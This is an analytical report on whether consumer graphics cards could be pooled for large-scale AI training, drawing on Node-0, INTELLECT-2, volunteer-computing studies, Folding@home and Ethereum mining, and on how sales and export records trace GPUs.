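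The first version of this system inherited a flaw from SWARM. Trainers sent work to new machines first to find out how fast they were. Slow machines kept joining and leaving, so they received a lot of work while faster ones waited. Pluralis fixed this by putting new machines at the back of the queue.

Averaging gradients was harder to fix. Hivemind's original method assumed groups of perhaps 50 to 100 cards per stage, but Node-0's stages usually had far fewer, and it often failed. Pluralis replaced it with a method that continues when cards leave. If three cards are averaging their gradients, each averages a third of the numbers. When one leaves halfway through, the other two still average their two-thirds, but the last third isn't averaged and still differs between them.

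These failures happened often. In some rounds, cards could average with only a tenth of their peers. Their copies of the stage then diverged, as did the copies on cards that arrived too late for a round. A new card first had to download 2.4 GB for each layer, which takes four minutes at 80 megabits per second.

Repeating every failed round would have delayed training, so Pluralis accepted some drift between the copies of the model. After every fifth step, the cards also averaged a small part of the model's parameters to bring the copies closer together. The system removed any card that failed two averaging rounds in a row.

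Node-0 had little protection against deliberate sabotage. It checked that participants were running the right code, but it didn't check their calculations.

### What Node-0 achieved

The model processed 36 billion tokens in a little over three weeks. Its loss fell to 2.75, which means its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The loss stayed close to that of a comparison model trained in one place, which is good evidence that neither the compression nor the drift did serious harm.

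Snewin doesn't report the finished model's results on any standard test. The model was probably weak, because it was trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter. The usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter, and INTELLECT-1 had about 100.

The total compute was 6 × (7.5 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^10), or about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That averages 9 × 10^14 operations per second over three weeks, which two or three H100s could sustain at 40% utilization. A small firm's server with eight H100s could have done the same work in six days.

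It is also much less than the peak speeds of consumer cards would suggest. At 30% utilization, 18 RTX 4090s or 120 RTX 3060s running continuously would have been enough. The 1,700 GPUs were probably never all present at once, since there were so few per stage, and those present must often have been idle. Of the 303 participants, 78 contributed at least 86% of the work.

Participants supplied nearly six GPUs each on average, so some must have had several machines or rented them. "Consumer-grade" therefore doesn't necessarily mean a gaming PC at home either.

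At Node-0's average speed, a training run would take about three and a half years to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Consilience and Covenant-72B both passed that threshold using data-center chips. Covenant-72B still used only about a twentieth of the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

Miahi's experiment spread the text generation for reinforcement learning across 14 Macs. That part is easy to divide because each machine can generate text independently of the others.

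Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this approach to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, over two weeks. Each step went as follows:

1. A central cluster sent the latest version of the model to contributors through relay servers.
2. Contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, usually 16 for each problem.
3. Checkers confirmed that the answers really came from the right model, while automatic tests marked them right or wrong.
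4. The central cluster updated the model.

Contributors had to download 62 GB for each new version of the model, which took 14 minutes on average. During the download, the cluster trained on answers from a version that was two steps old. In an earlier test on a smaller model, answers up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones.

Slow or missing cards cause more trouble in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, because the machines have to combine their results before their copies of the model drift too far apart. One such card can delay the others or distort the averaged result. In reinforcement learning, a slow card only contributes fewer answers.

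Generating text also needs only about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, an eighth of what training takes. The work is easier to check too, because a trusted machine can verify an answer up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated it and only needs to check a random sample.

Generation also uses most of the compute. In INTELLECT-2, contributors used about 4.5 times as much compute as the central cluster. One reason is that the cluster threw out any problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, since comparing them taught the model nothing. Contributors then had to generate more answers. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to grow as models attempt harder problems, because fewer answers will be useful.

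The paper gives no figure for total compute. If the steps took 22 minutes each and ran continuously for two weeks, and the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the project used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, mostly to generate text.

INTELLECT-2 was still a poor fit for ordinary gaming PCs. The model alone was almost twice the size of an RTX 5090's memory, so a contributor needed several cards. Downloading the model each time would take 83 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and the cluster would complete nearly four more steps in that time. Jaghouar and colleagues report that some contributors used servers full of H100s, which returned their answers sooner.

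The improvement was small. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralized setup, according to Epoch AI.

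### The gap to the largest models

At the end of 2025, distributed training runs were a thousand times smaller than those of the biggest models, but the gap seemed to be closing. By Epoch AI's count, distributed runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the biggest models. At those rates, distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years.

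The largest distributed training runs have hardly grown since. Epoch AI put them at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B falls inside that range. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now. If the biggest models have kept growing fivefold a year and no larger distributed run has gone unnoticed, they now use about 5,000 times as much training compute as the largest distributed run. The gap is much wider for consumer hardware, since Node-0 used about 300 times less compute than Covenant-72B.

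The 20-fold annual growth rate also depends heavily on how small the first projects were. Between the end of INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and the announcement of Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record grew about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the growth of the biggest models.

Epoch AI probably also overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. Its estimate was 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centers. At that speed the run would have finished in about six days, but it was already under way in December 2025 and its developers didn't announce the result until March. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 4,000 times slower than those data centers.

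### Whether consumer swarms will grow

Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that home hardware could eventually train the best models. Better methods can make up for slow connections, and consumer cards can hold large models one layer at a time. A layer of Llama 3 70B, for instance, takes only about 2 GB. Long also doesn't think low efficiency matters much, because people will choose the best model even if it cost more to train, and the largest pool of hardware will produce that model.

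Long cites Bitcoin as evidence that such a pool could form. Bitcoin miners drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw.

Node-0 supports this argument's point about connections. The point about memory is weaker, because 2 GB is only enough to store the layer. Training the layer takes about eight times as much memory, which would fill a 16 GB card.

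The comparison with Bitcoin has also weakened. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 1.9 gigawatts, so the ratio had fallen from 70 to about nine. Bitcoin miners also use specialized chips that can't train a model. Epoch AI estimates that all their equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data center of roughly one gigawatt.

Many researchers doubt that distributed pretraining will ever be practical. Cruz recalls a debate in October 2025 in which a leading researcher compared it to "fighting gravity". Cruz sees Orion-100B as an answer to such doubts because it trained at a reasonable speed on GPUs that cost as little as $1.25 an hour. But those GPUs all came from commercial providers and had a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, more than 40 times that of a 20-megabit home connection. Macrocosmos plans to try mixed hardware, open participation and machines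 that can drop out at short notice before it brings consumer cards into training at that scale.

Epoch AI takes a position between the two and thinks today's distributed networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Snewin is also cautious and expects decentralized training to take a long time to become competitive with data centers.

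## How many machines a run could recruit and keep

An organizer can use only the gaming cards whose owners agree to take part. Four fractions separate the 250 million cards in use from the computing power that a run could rely on:

- fit: the share of cards with enough memory for the job
- join: the share of those cards whose owners sign up
- hours: the share of the day when a recruited card is free to work
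- stay: the share of recruits still taking part when the run ends

steady cards = cards in use × fit × join × hours × stay

A steady card means one card's worth of round-the-clock work, so three PCs that each run eight hours a day count as one.

The Steam survey gives the first fraction. The best evidence on the other three comes from volunteer computing projects, which have asked the public for spare computer time since the 1990s.

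### How many hours a day a home PC is free

SETI@home, which searched radio signals from space for signs of other civilizations, was one of the largest of these projects. Its volunteers ran a program called BOINC, which computes when the owner's settings allow and records when it could do so.

Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson (2008), in *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems*, analyzed availability records from 112,268 computers, about 81% of them in homes. The average computer was available 62% of the time, or about 15 hours a day. Over 40% of the computers were available at least 80% of the time, and the rest were spread almost evenly between 0% and 80%.

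An earlier snapshot gives nearly the same result. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, by Anderson and Fedak, examined 331,785 SETI@home computers in February 2006. BOINC was running 81% of the time, was allowed to compute for 84% of that time, and got about 90% of the processor's time while computing. These figures multiply to 61%.

Both studies measured main processors, and gaming cards would probably do worse. In 2006, 72% of users let BOINC work while they were using the computer, but few people would let it use their graphics card during a game. Running a card at full load also adds heat, noise and a larger electricity bill. An organizer can't count on more machines being available at night, either. In the time zone that includes France, Germany and Spain, availability between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. was about 20% below its maximum, perhaps because people switched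 their PCs off.

Training also needs long unbroken sessions. The computers Kondo and colleagues studied averaged 20 hours per session, with a median of eight. *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, by Javadi, Kondo and colleagues, reports 102 million sessions on about 230,000 computers between April 2007 and January 2009, totaling 57,800 years, or only five hours per session. The first average is higher largely because it was calculated by averaging each computer's sessions and then averaging across computers, so a PC that stopped and started all day counted the same as one that ran for a week.

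Most of the useful time came from a minority of sessions. About a fifth of the computers had no regular pattern, and among these the longest 20% of sessions supplied about 90% of the available time.

### How long volunteers stay

Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, followed 2.7 million SETI@home computers from 2006 to 2010. They defined a computer's lifetime as the time between its first and last contact with the project and found that lifetimes fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for the failure of machine parts:

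share remaining after t days = exp(−(t / 135)^0.58)

The paper doesn't state the unit of time, but days are the only one that makes sense of the numbers. The curve gives these results:

| Time since joining | Share still taking part |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 84% |
| 30 days | 66% |
| 100 days | 43% |
| 200 days | 28% |

An exponent below 1 means people become less likely to quit the longer they stay. A third of recruits leave in the first month, but two-thirds of those who last 100 days last another 100. A 100-day run that recruited everyone on the first day would have 60% of them on average and 43% at the end.

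The average lifetime on this curve is about 210 days, while Anderson and Fedak found 91 days. Their figure is too low, as they acknowledge, because it leaves out every computer that was still active, including those that stay the longest.

Faster computers and those with more memory tended to leave sooner, and Heien and colleagues couldn't explain why. If gaming cards followed the same pattern, a run would lose its best machines first.

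A project can replace the people who leave only by recruiting constantly. The number of active machines equals the number that join each day multiplied by their average lifetime in days. To keep 100,000 machines active, a project needs 1,100 new ones a day if the average lifetime is 91 days, and about 480 if it is 210 days. SETI@home had only 300,000 to 350,000 active computers at any time, although 2.7 million took part in under five years.

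### What churn costs in training

A training run has to send a new machine the current model before the machine can contribute, whereas SETI@home could give it a small piece of work straight away. In the Bengali language project described in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021), a machine that had missed a step had to download the latest parameters and the training method's running averages from an up-to-date participant before it could help again.

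At 12 bytes per parameter, that download is about 7.2 gigabytes for a model with 600 million parameters. It takes about ten minutes at 100 megabits per second, or 3% of a five-hour session. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 24 minutes, or 8%. A PC that was off overnight has to download everything again, because the other machines have changed the model since.

Someone also has to send the data to each newcomer. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need 48 minutes to bring one newcomer up to date on the smaller model. If 110,000 PCs each rejoined once a day, the project would have to send an average of 73 gigabits per second. This would require servers or a very good system for dividing the uploads among participants.

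Slow or absent machines can also make the others wait. Kondo and colleagues simulated a job in which all the computers had to synchronize every ten minutes. They chose computers that had been reliable over the previous two months, but performance dropped sharply once the group reached 300, because one computer that had almost always been available before was almost never available during the test week. The job often ran at least ten times as fast when they instead chose computers with similar patterns of availability.

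Even if each machine has only a 1% chance of dropping out during an exchange, an exchange among 300 machines succeeds just 5% of the time. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, most training steps had at least one participant with network trouble. They therefore averaged results in small groups and reshuffled the groups between rounds. At the same 1% failure rate, a group of 16 would succeed 85% of the time, and three rounds are enough to combine the results of 4,096 machines. A failure then affects only one group, but Node-0's trouble with failed averages shows that the problem isn't fully solved.

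The Bengali project's 40 volunteers contributed 91 devices over eight days, with 15 to 35 usually active at once. The median volunteer supplied about a day and a half of GPU time, and the organizers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. The volunteers had unusually good reasons to take part, since 30 of them spoke Bengali and few Bengali language models existed.

### Folding@home in 2020

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, gathered more volunteered computing power than any other project. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that about 30,000 devices were taking part at the start of 2020. The project then announced that it would study the virus behind COVID-19, and over 400,000 more joined within two weeks.

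Fear of the pandemic drew volunteers to Folding@home, but IPS News also credits a public appeal by Nvidia on March 13 and the end of SETI@home on March 31, which left tens of thousands of people looking for another project. So many joined that Folding@home's servers were overloaded and it ran out of simulations to hand out. Companies including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Oracle helped the project expand its servers.

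Counts of participants at the peak vary. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports more than a million devices after less than three months. Diskin and colleagues mention over 700,000 volunteers in April 2020. A university news article by Strait (2020) reports over 4 million computers that June. Some of these figures count people and others count devices, and the highest may include everyone who joined at any point during the surge.

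The number of GPUs is better established. Zimmerman and colleagues counted about 280,000 in a three-day window, along with 4.8 million processor cores.

Folding@home's peak speed is uncertain. The usual figure is 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. But Zimmerman and colleagues, who include members of the Folding@home team, put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

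The gap arises partly because the two counts cover different periods. Zimmerman and colleagues counted machines that took part within three days, whereas the public website uses a longer window, which a user in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* understood to be 50 days. A long window includes many people who have already left, especially after a surge. Changing the website's format also raised the published speed tenfold overnight, according to another thread, *F@H OS Stats*.

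Both speeds are also measured in "x86-equivalent" FLOP, which count the operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same simulation. Zimmerman and colleagues assumed that each GPU performed 1.67 trillion operations per second but counted this as 3.53 trillion x86-equivalent operations. Undoing that conversion halves the total again.

| Measure of the peak | FLOP/s | Total over 100 days (FLOP) |
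|---|---|---|
| Usual public figure | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Three-day count | 1.01 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Three-day count, operations actually performed | 5.3 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The lower figures are deliberately cautious because they assume every GPU was slower than a pre-2015 card. Still, it is far from certain that Folding@home could have performed 10^25 operations in 100 days.

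A crowd of the same size would be much faster today. If 280,000 average gaming cards trained at 30% utilization around the clock, they would reach 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than any estimate of Folding@home's peak.

The surge also faded. Folding@home's review of 2020 gives the peak but not the number of devices left at year's end, so the size of the drop after one year is unclear. One hobbyist who joined in February 2020 quit in January 2021 because the extra electricity cost $250 a month. By October 2025 the project's speed had fallen to 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s in x86-equivalent terms, about 1% of the commonly cited peak.

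Folding@home's work is far easier to spread across many machines than training is. The project splits a problem into simulations that run independently. A PC downloads one from the server, runs it for anywhere from tens of minutes to a few days, and uploads the result. If the PC drops out, the project can give the same simulation to another PC without delaying the others. Researchers do use the results of one batch to choose starting points for the next. But in training, machines can't work separately for long, because each step builds on the last.

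### Ethereum, the largest paid pool

Far more people contributed gaming cards when they were paid to. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid "miners" to solve mathematical puzzles that suited GPUs. Nobody registered the cards, but the network's total speed gives a rough count. It peaked in mid-2022 at about 10^15 attempts, or hashes, per second. Popular cards made between 30 million and 100 million per second, so at an average of 50 million the network had the equivalent of 20 million GPUs.

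The number of GPUs mining Ethereum may have been nearer 15 million than 20 million, because some miners used specialized machines. Both figures are plausible, given that manufacturers shipped 129 million graphics boards from 2020 to 2022. Twenty million would be about 70 times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak.

Ethereum issued roughly 14,000 new coins a day, including minor rewards, worth about $28 million at $2,000 each. That was $1.40 a day for each of its 20 million cards, well above the cost of electricity in most places. When Ethereum changed its design and stopped paying miners, it lost all of those cards at once.

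Mining also needed only a few gigabytes of memory per card and hardly any internet traffic, so miners often attached half a dozen cards to one cheap computer. Many of those machines would have been poorly suited to training.

### Rental marketplaces and their counts

Owners can rent out their cards through online marketplaces. Salad, which specializes in gaming PCs, has advertised more than 60,000 GPUs active each day. In 100 days, these could do about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training if they were average cards that each worked eight hours a day, lost a fifth of that time to uploads, and ran at 30% utilization for the rest. But cards that are active each day may not be online all day, and other customers would want many of them.

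Some marketplaces have published much larger counts that turned out to be wrong. In April 2024 io.net, a marketplace that pays suppliers in cryptocurrency, tightened its checks after an attack, and its count of active GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. People had an incentive to register fake GPUs because they hoped to earn tokens for them. A count of registered cards is therefore weak evidence. A count of cards that recently passed a speed test is better, and the number of hours customers paid for is better still.

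### Whether renting out a card pays

Whether an owner would rent out a card depends mainly on the rental price and the electricity bill. Cruz gives data-center prices of $1.25 an hour for an A100 and $50 an hour for eight B200s, which work out to between 25 and 40 cents an hour for every 100 teraFLOP/s of peak training speed.

A gaming card should earn less per teraFLOP/s, because it has less memory, a slower connection and an owner who may want it back. In the next table, it is assumed to earn half as much. The table includes 80 to 100 watts of power use for the rest of the PC and shows results with electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the average for American homes, and at the 40 cents that many German households pay.

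| Card | Power, with PC | Electricity per hour at 18 cents | Electricity per hour at 40 cents | Estimated rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 550 watts | 10 cents | 22 cents | 21 to 33 cents |
| RTX 3060 | 250 watts | 4.5 cents | 10 cents | 3 to 5 cents |

An American with an RTX 4090 could make 11 to 23 cents an hour, or $26 to $55 a month at eight hours a day, if customers rented every available hour and the marketplace charged no fee. The owner of an RTX 3060 would roughly break even in the United States and lose money in Germany. Payment would therefore probably attract owners of fast cards, but most of the 250 million cards would earn too little to be worth the trouble.

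The organizer of a paid run would also have little reason to choose gaming cards. At these rents, crossing 10^25 FLOP with 26,000 RTX 4090s for 90 days would cost about $12 million to $19 million in the ideal case. Using H100s at the full price per teraFLOP/s would cost $18 million to $28 million. The gaming cards are a third cheaper if distributing the work wastes none of their computing power, but the H100s are cheaper once it wastes more than a third. The organizer would also have far fewer people to manage with H100s.

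### From 250 million cards to a steady run

The low, middle and high cases below use the same 250 million cards and vary the four fractions.

To count as fit, a machine needs at least 16 GB of memory in the low case, 12 GB in the middle case and 8 GB in the high case. The high case assumes that the project can split its model into small pieces, as Node-0 did.

The share of owners who join is the hardest to estimate. Anderson and Fedak calculated that about 0.1% of the world's PCs took part in volunteer computing in 2006 and thought the share could grow 10 or 100 times. In 2020, during the pandemic, Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs were still only about 0.1% of a stock this size. The middle case uses 0.1%. The low case uses 0.01%, which is close to 30,000 devices, and the high case uses 1%, about an eighth of Ethereum's share.

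The high case assumes machines are available 15 hours a day, as SETI@home's computers were. The low and middle cases assume fewer hours to allow for the heavier demands on a gaming card. The middle case for the share of machines that stay comes from the lifetime curve at 100 days. The low and high cases are judgments. The low case allows for owners of better machines, who may leave sooner, and the high case allows for payment, which may persuade more of them to stay.

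| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for the job | 22% | 44% | 84% |
| Owners who join | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cards recruited | 5,500 | 110,000 | 2.1 million |
| Hours available per day | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Share that stays | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| Steady cards | about 280 | 16,000 | 790,000 |
| Average peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | 78 | 62 | 45 |
| Training speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 8.5 × 10^18 |
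| Total over 100 days (FLOP) | 4 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^25 |

The training speeds assume 30% utilization and a fifth of the time lost to uploads.

In the middle case, 110,000 recruited machines do as much training as about 600 H100s, or 75 of the eight-GPU servers that small firms own. Over 100 days they would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, but reach only a fifth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The high case would reach about seven times that threshold, and the low case wouldn't reach the EU's lower figure of 10^23 FLOP.

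Most of that range comes from the share of owners who join, which varies by a factor of 100 between the low and high cases. None of the other fractions varies by more than a factor of four, so better measurements of graphics memory or upload speeds would do little to narrow the estimate.

A run could also be slower than the low case. Node-0 averaged about a sixth of the low case's speed, though it had none of the publicity of a pandemic project.

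Multiplying the fractions also assumes that they are independent. Kondo and colleagues found almost no link between a computer's speed and its availability, which supports the assumption for the hours a machine is available. But better machines tend to leave sooner, which counts against the assumption for how long machines stay. Some owners also bring many machines. In 2006 most SETI@home users had a single computer, but most of the computers belonged to users with several, and one user had 2,987. A project that recruited a few users with many computers could grow faster than its share of all owners suggests, and would lose more when one of them quit.

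Anderson and Fedak made a similar calculation for SETI@home. They started with 535 teraFLOP/s of hardware and multiplied by 0.28 to allow for switched-off computers, other uses and checking, which left 150 teraFLOP/s. Checking alone roughly halved the total, because the project gave every task to two volunteers and compared their answers. If a training run had to guard against sabotage in the same way, every total in the table would fall by half.

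### Epoch AI's ceiling

Epoch AI used the size of other decentralized networks to estimate that training networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times. Combined with longer runs, that growth would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute, but Epoch AI still thought such projects were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Folding@home sets the lower end of the range. Its usually cited peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s is 30 times the speed of a network that runs at 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That peak is less than three times Epoch AI's figure for Covenant-72B's network, but Epoch's figure was probably too high. The peak is 35 times the speed implied by Covenant-72B's training record, or 14 times using Zimmerman and colleagues' three-day count for Folding@home.

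The upper estimate is based on Bitcoin. Epoch AI valued the network's equipment by multiplying its speed by the installation cost per unit of speed. The same money would pay for an AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison shows how much money people will invest in a decentralized network that pays them. A training network would need a similar source of income, and none has one yet.

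Ethereum is a closer comparison because its miners used ordinary graphics cards. If 20 million cards averaged 25 teraFLOP/s, running around the clock but with the funnel's other losses, they could have trained a model at about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 1,700 times Covenant-72B's speed and well inside Epoch AI's range. This estimate ignores the cards' small memory and the miners' poor connections. A network in the upper half of the range is therefore physically possible, but the only precedent with this kind of hardware cost tens of millions of dollars a day.

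Epoch AI also considered idle data-center chips. It counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute worldwide, with less than 2% in each of the largest data centers. Much of the rest may sit unused for long periods, but Epoch AI thought decentralized projects would get access to only a fraction of it.

The paper's conclusion that the rapid growth of decentralized runs could last another three to six years doesn't follow from its numbers. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase would take 2.8, so runs would reach the ceiling sooner. Growth has since slowed sharply, which makes the question less pressing.

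The main judgment holds up better. The biggest models now use perhaps 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Even a network on the scale of Bitcoin would barely match them, and if their training compute grew fivefold a year, they would be far ahead again within 12 months. The funnel's high case provides less than a thirtieth of the compute they use.

### Recruiting in public

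Large volunteer projects leave public evidence of their activity. Folding@home published running totals of participating machines on its website, and Zimmerman and colleagues could map the participants from their internet addresses. The much smaller Bengali project had a public page where volunteers could watch the model improve.

With machines staying in the project for an average of 91 days, the middle case would need about 1,200 new ones a day to maintain its numbers, so the project would have to keep advertising throughout the run.

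Paid recruitment may be less visible. A customer who rents cards through a marketplace doesn't have to tell the cards' owners what the work is for. But the marketplace's billing records would still show who rented the cards.

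## What sales records show about where cards end up

Several companies record the sale of a new graphics card before it reaches its first owner. An investigator who has the card can often use their records to find out who bought it. Starting from the factory and finding where a card is now is much harder, because no single company records every step and most of the records end with the first retail sale.

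### One gaming card, from factory to second owner

Nvidia sells chips to board makers such as Asus and MSI, which build the cards and give each one a serial number. Distributors buy the cards in bulk and supply retailers and system integrators, the companies that assemble PCs. The first owner buys a separate card or a finished PC and may sell it a few years later.

| Step | Usual records | Who has them | How long they last |
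|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker to board maker | invoice, chip batch numbers | both companies | several years, under tax law |
| Board maker to distributor | invoice, packing list, customs entry | both companies, customs | five years for US importers |
| Distributor to retailer or integrator | invoice, sometimes serial numbers | both companies | varies by country (eight years for German invoices) |
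| Retailer to first owner | receipt, card payment, delivery address | retailer, bank | usually several years |
| Warranty | serial number, name and address, if the owner registers | board maker | at least the warranty period, commonly three years |
| First owner to second owner | online listing and payment, or nothing | marketplace, bank | varies |

Customs agencies already have the import entries. An American investigator would normally need a subpoena for the other records, and investigators elsewhere would need the local equivalent. Requests to foreign companies often have to go through the companies' governments, which can take months.

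An import entry lists the importer, the type of goods, the quantity and the value, but usually no serial numbers. Customs officials can therefore estimate how many cards a distributor brought into a country, but they can't identify a particular card.

If police find a gaming card in a seized server, the board maker can look up the serial number and name the distributor. The distributor may be able to name the retailer, and the retailer may be able to find the receipt. The trace fails if any of these companies didn't scan serial numbers. A cash sale leaves no record of the buyer's name, and if the card was sold inside a PC, the integrator may have recorded only the PC's serial number.

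A warranty claim can provide a more recent address than the receipt, because the board maker needs to know where to send the repaired card. But many owners never register their cards or make a claim.

Sales records usually don't show who owns a card after it is sold second-hand. An in-person cash sale creates no record. Online marketplaces in the EU must report sellers who make at least 30 sales or more than €2,000 in a year to the tax authorities. The sale of a single high-end card could exceed €2,000, but the report gives the seller's identity and income, not the product or the buyer.

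A card's serial number doesn't always stay with its chip. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a press investigation of the trade in restricted GPUs, found Chinese repair shops that salvage valuable parts from dead boards. If a shop moves a working chip to another board, the old board's serial number can no longer be used to trace the chip.

Records also expire while cards are still in use, so importers may already have thrown away the paperwork for many older cards that still appear in the Steam survey.

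### A form for RTX 5090 buyers

In the fall of 2026, the American retailer Micro Center began keeping more detailed records of some sales. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* reports that a customer buying a PC with an RTX 5090 had to let the store scan their driver's license and declare that the PC would stay in the United States. According to 快科技's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), the form has fields for the buyer's legal name, home address, phone number and email. Buyers who aren't the end user must also give that person's name, the place of installation and the intended use.

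Few other retail records include a place of installation, but accounts differ on whether this form identifies the individual card. 快科技 reports that the form has no serial number. In HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026), the store manager reportedly told the customer that the hardware was traceable by serial number. Both accounts could be true if the store scans the number at checkout and keeps it separately from the form.

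The reports rest mainly on customers' posts on Reddit, and the policy was two days old when the manager described it. The form follows federal guidance but doesn't appear to be a federal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). Other retailers can therefore ignore it, although one person reported filling in a similar, longer form at a different shop in 2025. TechSpot raises the case of a buyer who sells the PC years later to someone who then sends it abroad. The form would lead investigators to the first buyer, who might remember little about the next owner.

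### Small servers leave a fuller record

A firm that buys an eight-GPU server usually gets a written quote, pays by bank transfer and tells the integrator where to deliver it. If the firm also buys on-site support, the integrator needs an address for its technicians and a serial number to check that the server is covered. These records stay current as long as the firm renews the contract.

Export screening adds more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests what sellers of advanced chips should ask their customers. The bureau, which runs US export controls, wants to know:

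- the customer's name, address, line of business and role in the sale
- whether the customer will use the chips, stock them, resell them or rent out access to them
- the end user's name and address, if different
- the delivery and installation addresses
- where the customer's parent company has its headquarters

Under the voluntary guidance, a customer should also sign a certification. Much of the guidance covers domestic as well as foreign buyers. Exporters must keep records of controlled sales for five years and produce them when the bureau asks.

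The guidance also lists warning signs, including a residential address with no other place of use when the order is too large for personal use. This would apply to a company that had dozens of H100s delivered to a house, but not to a gamer who bought one RTX 5090. Under the guidance, sellers should also look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 7,800 H100s. Small fleets are far below that level, so there may be no reason for anyone to read their paperwork, even if it is good.

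The records are also only as reliable as the seller. Fortune (2025) reported on an indictment whose defendants included the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. If a seller helps divert GPUs, investigators can't trust its customer records and need evidence from banks, shippers or the manufacturer.

### Which gaming cards need an export license

Export controls create government records for a few gaming cards. Since November 2023, the United States has restricted exports to China of cards at least as fast as the RTX 4090. The rules set a main limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

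An RTX 5070 scores about 2,000, an RTX 4090 about 5,300 (330 × 16), an RTX 5090 about 6,700 and an H100 about 15,800. Nvidia makes separate versions of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, the 5090 D and 5090 D V2.

The 2023 rule requires notifying the government about a small number of high-end gaming chips, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Most gaming cards are too slow to fall under the rule.

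U.S. export rules for advanced chips have changed several times since 2023. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. In May, the bureau confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026), so exporters have to find out who owns a customer as well as where it is.

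In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

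The November rule also requires a license for chips going to a data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s or 2,300 RTX 4090s. Sites that share work over a network count together toward that threshold.

### How known diversions came to light

The clearest case involving gaming cards is ALX Solutions, a small California company. In December 2024, US customs checked a shipment that included H100s and RTX 4090s, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

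The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes how investigators compared ALX's export records with the payments it received. The export records for at least 21 shipments named shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia as recipients. Those companies never paid ALX, but firms in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Investigators then searched ALX's office and found messages about the shipments on the two defendants' phones. ALX had also opened shortly after the license requirement began, which the bureau's guidance tells sellers to watch for.

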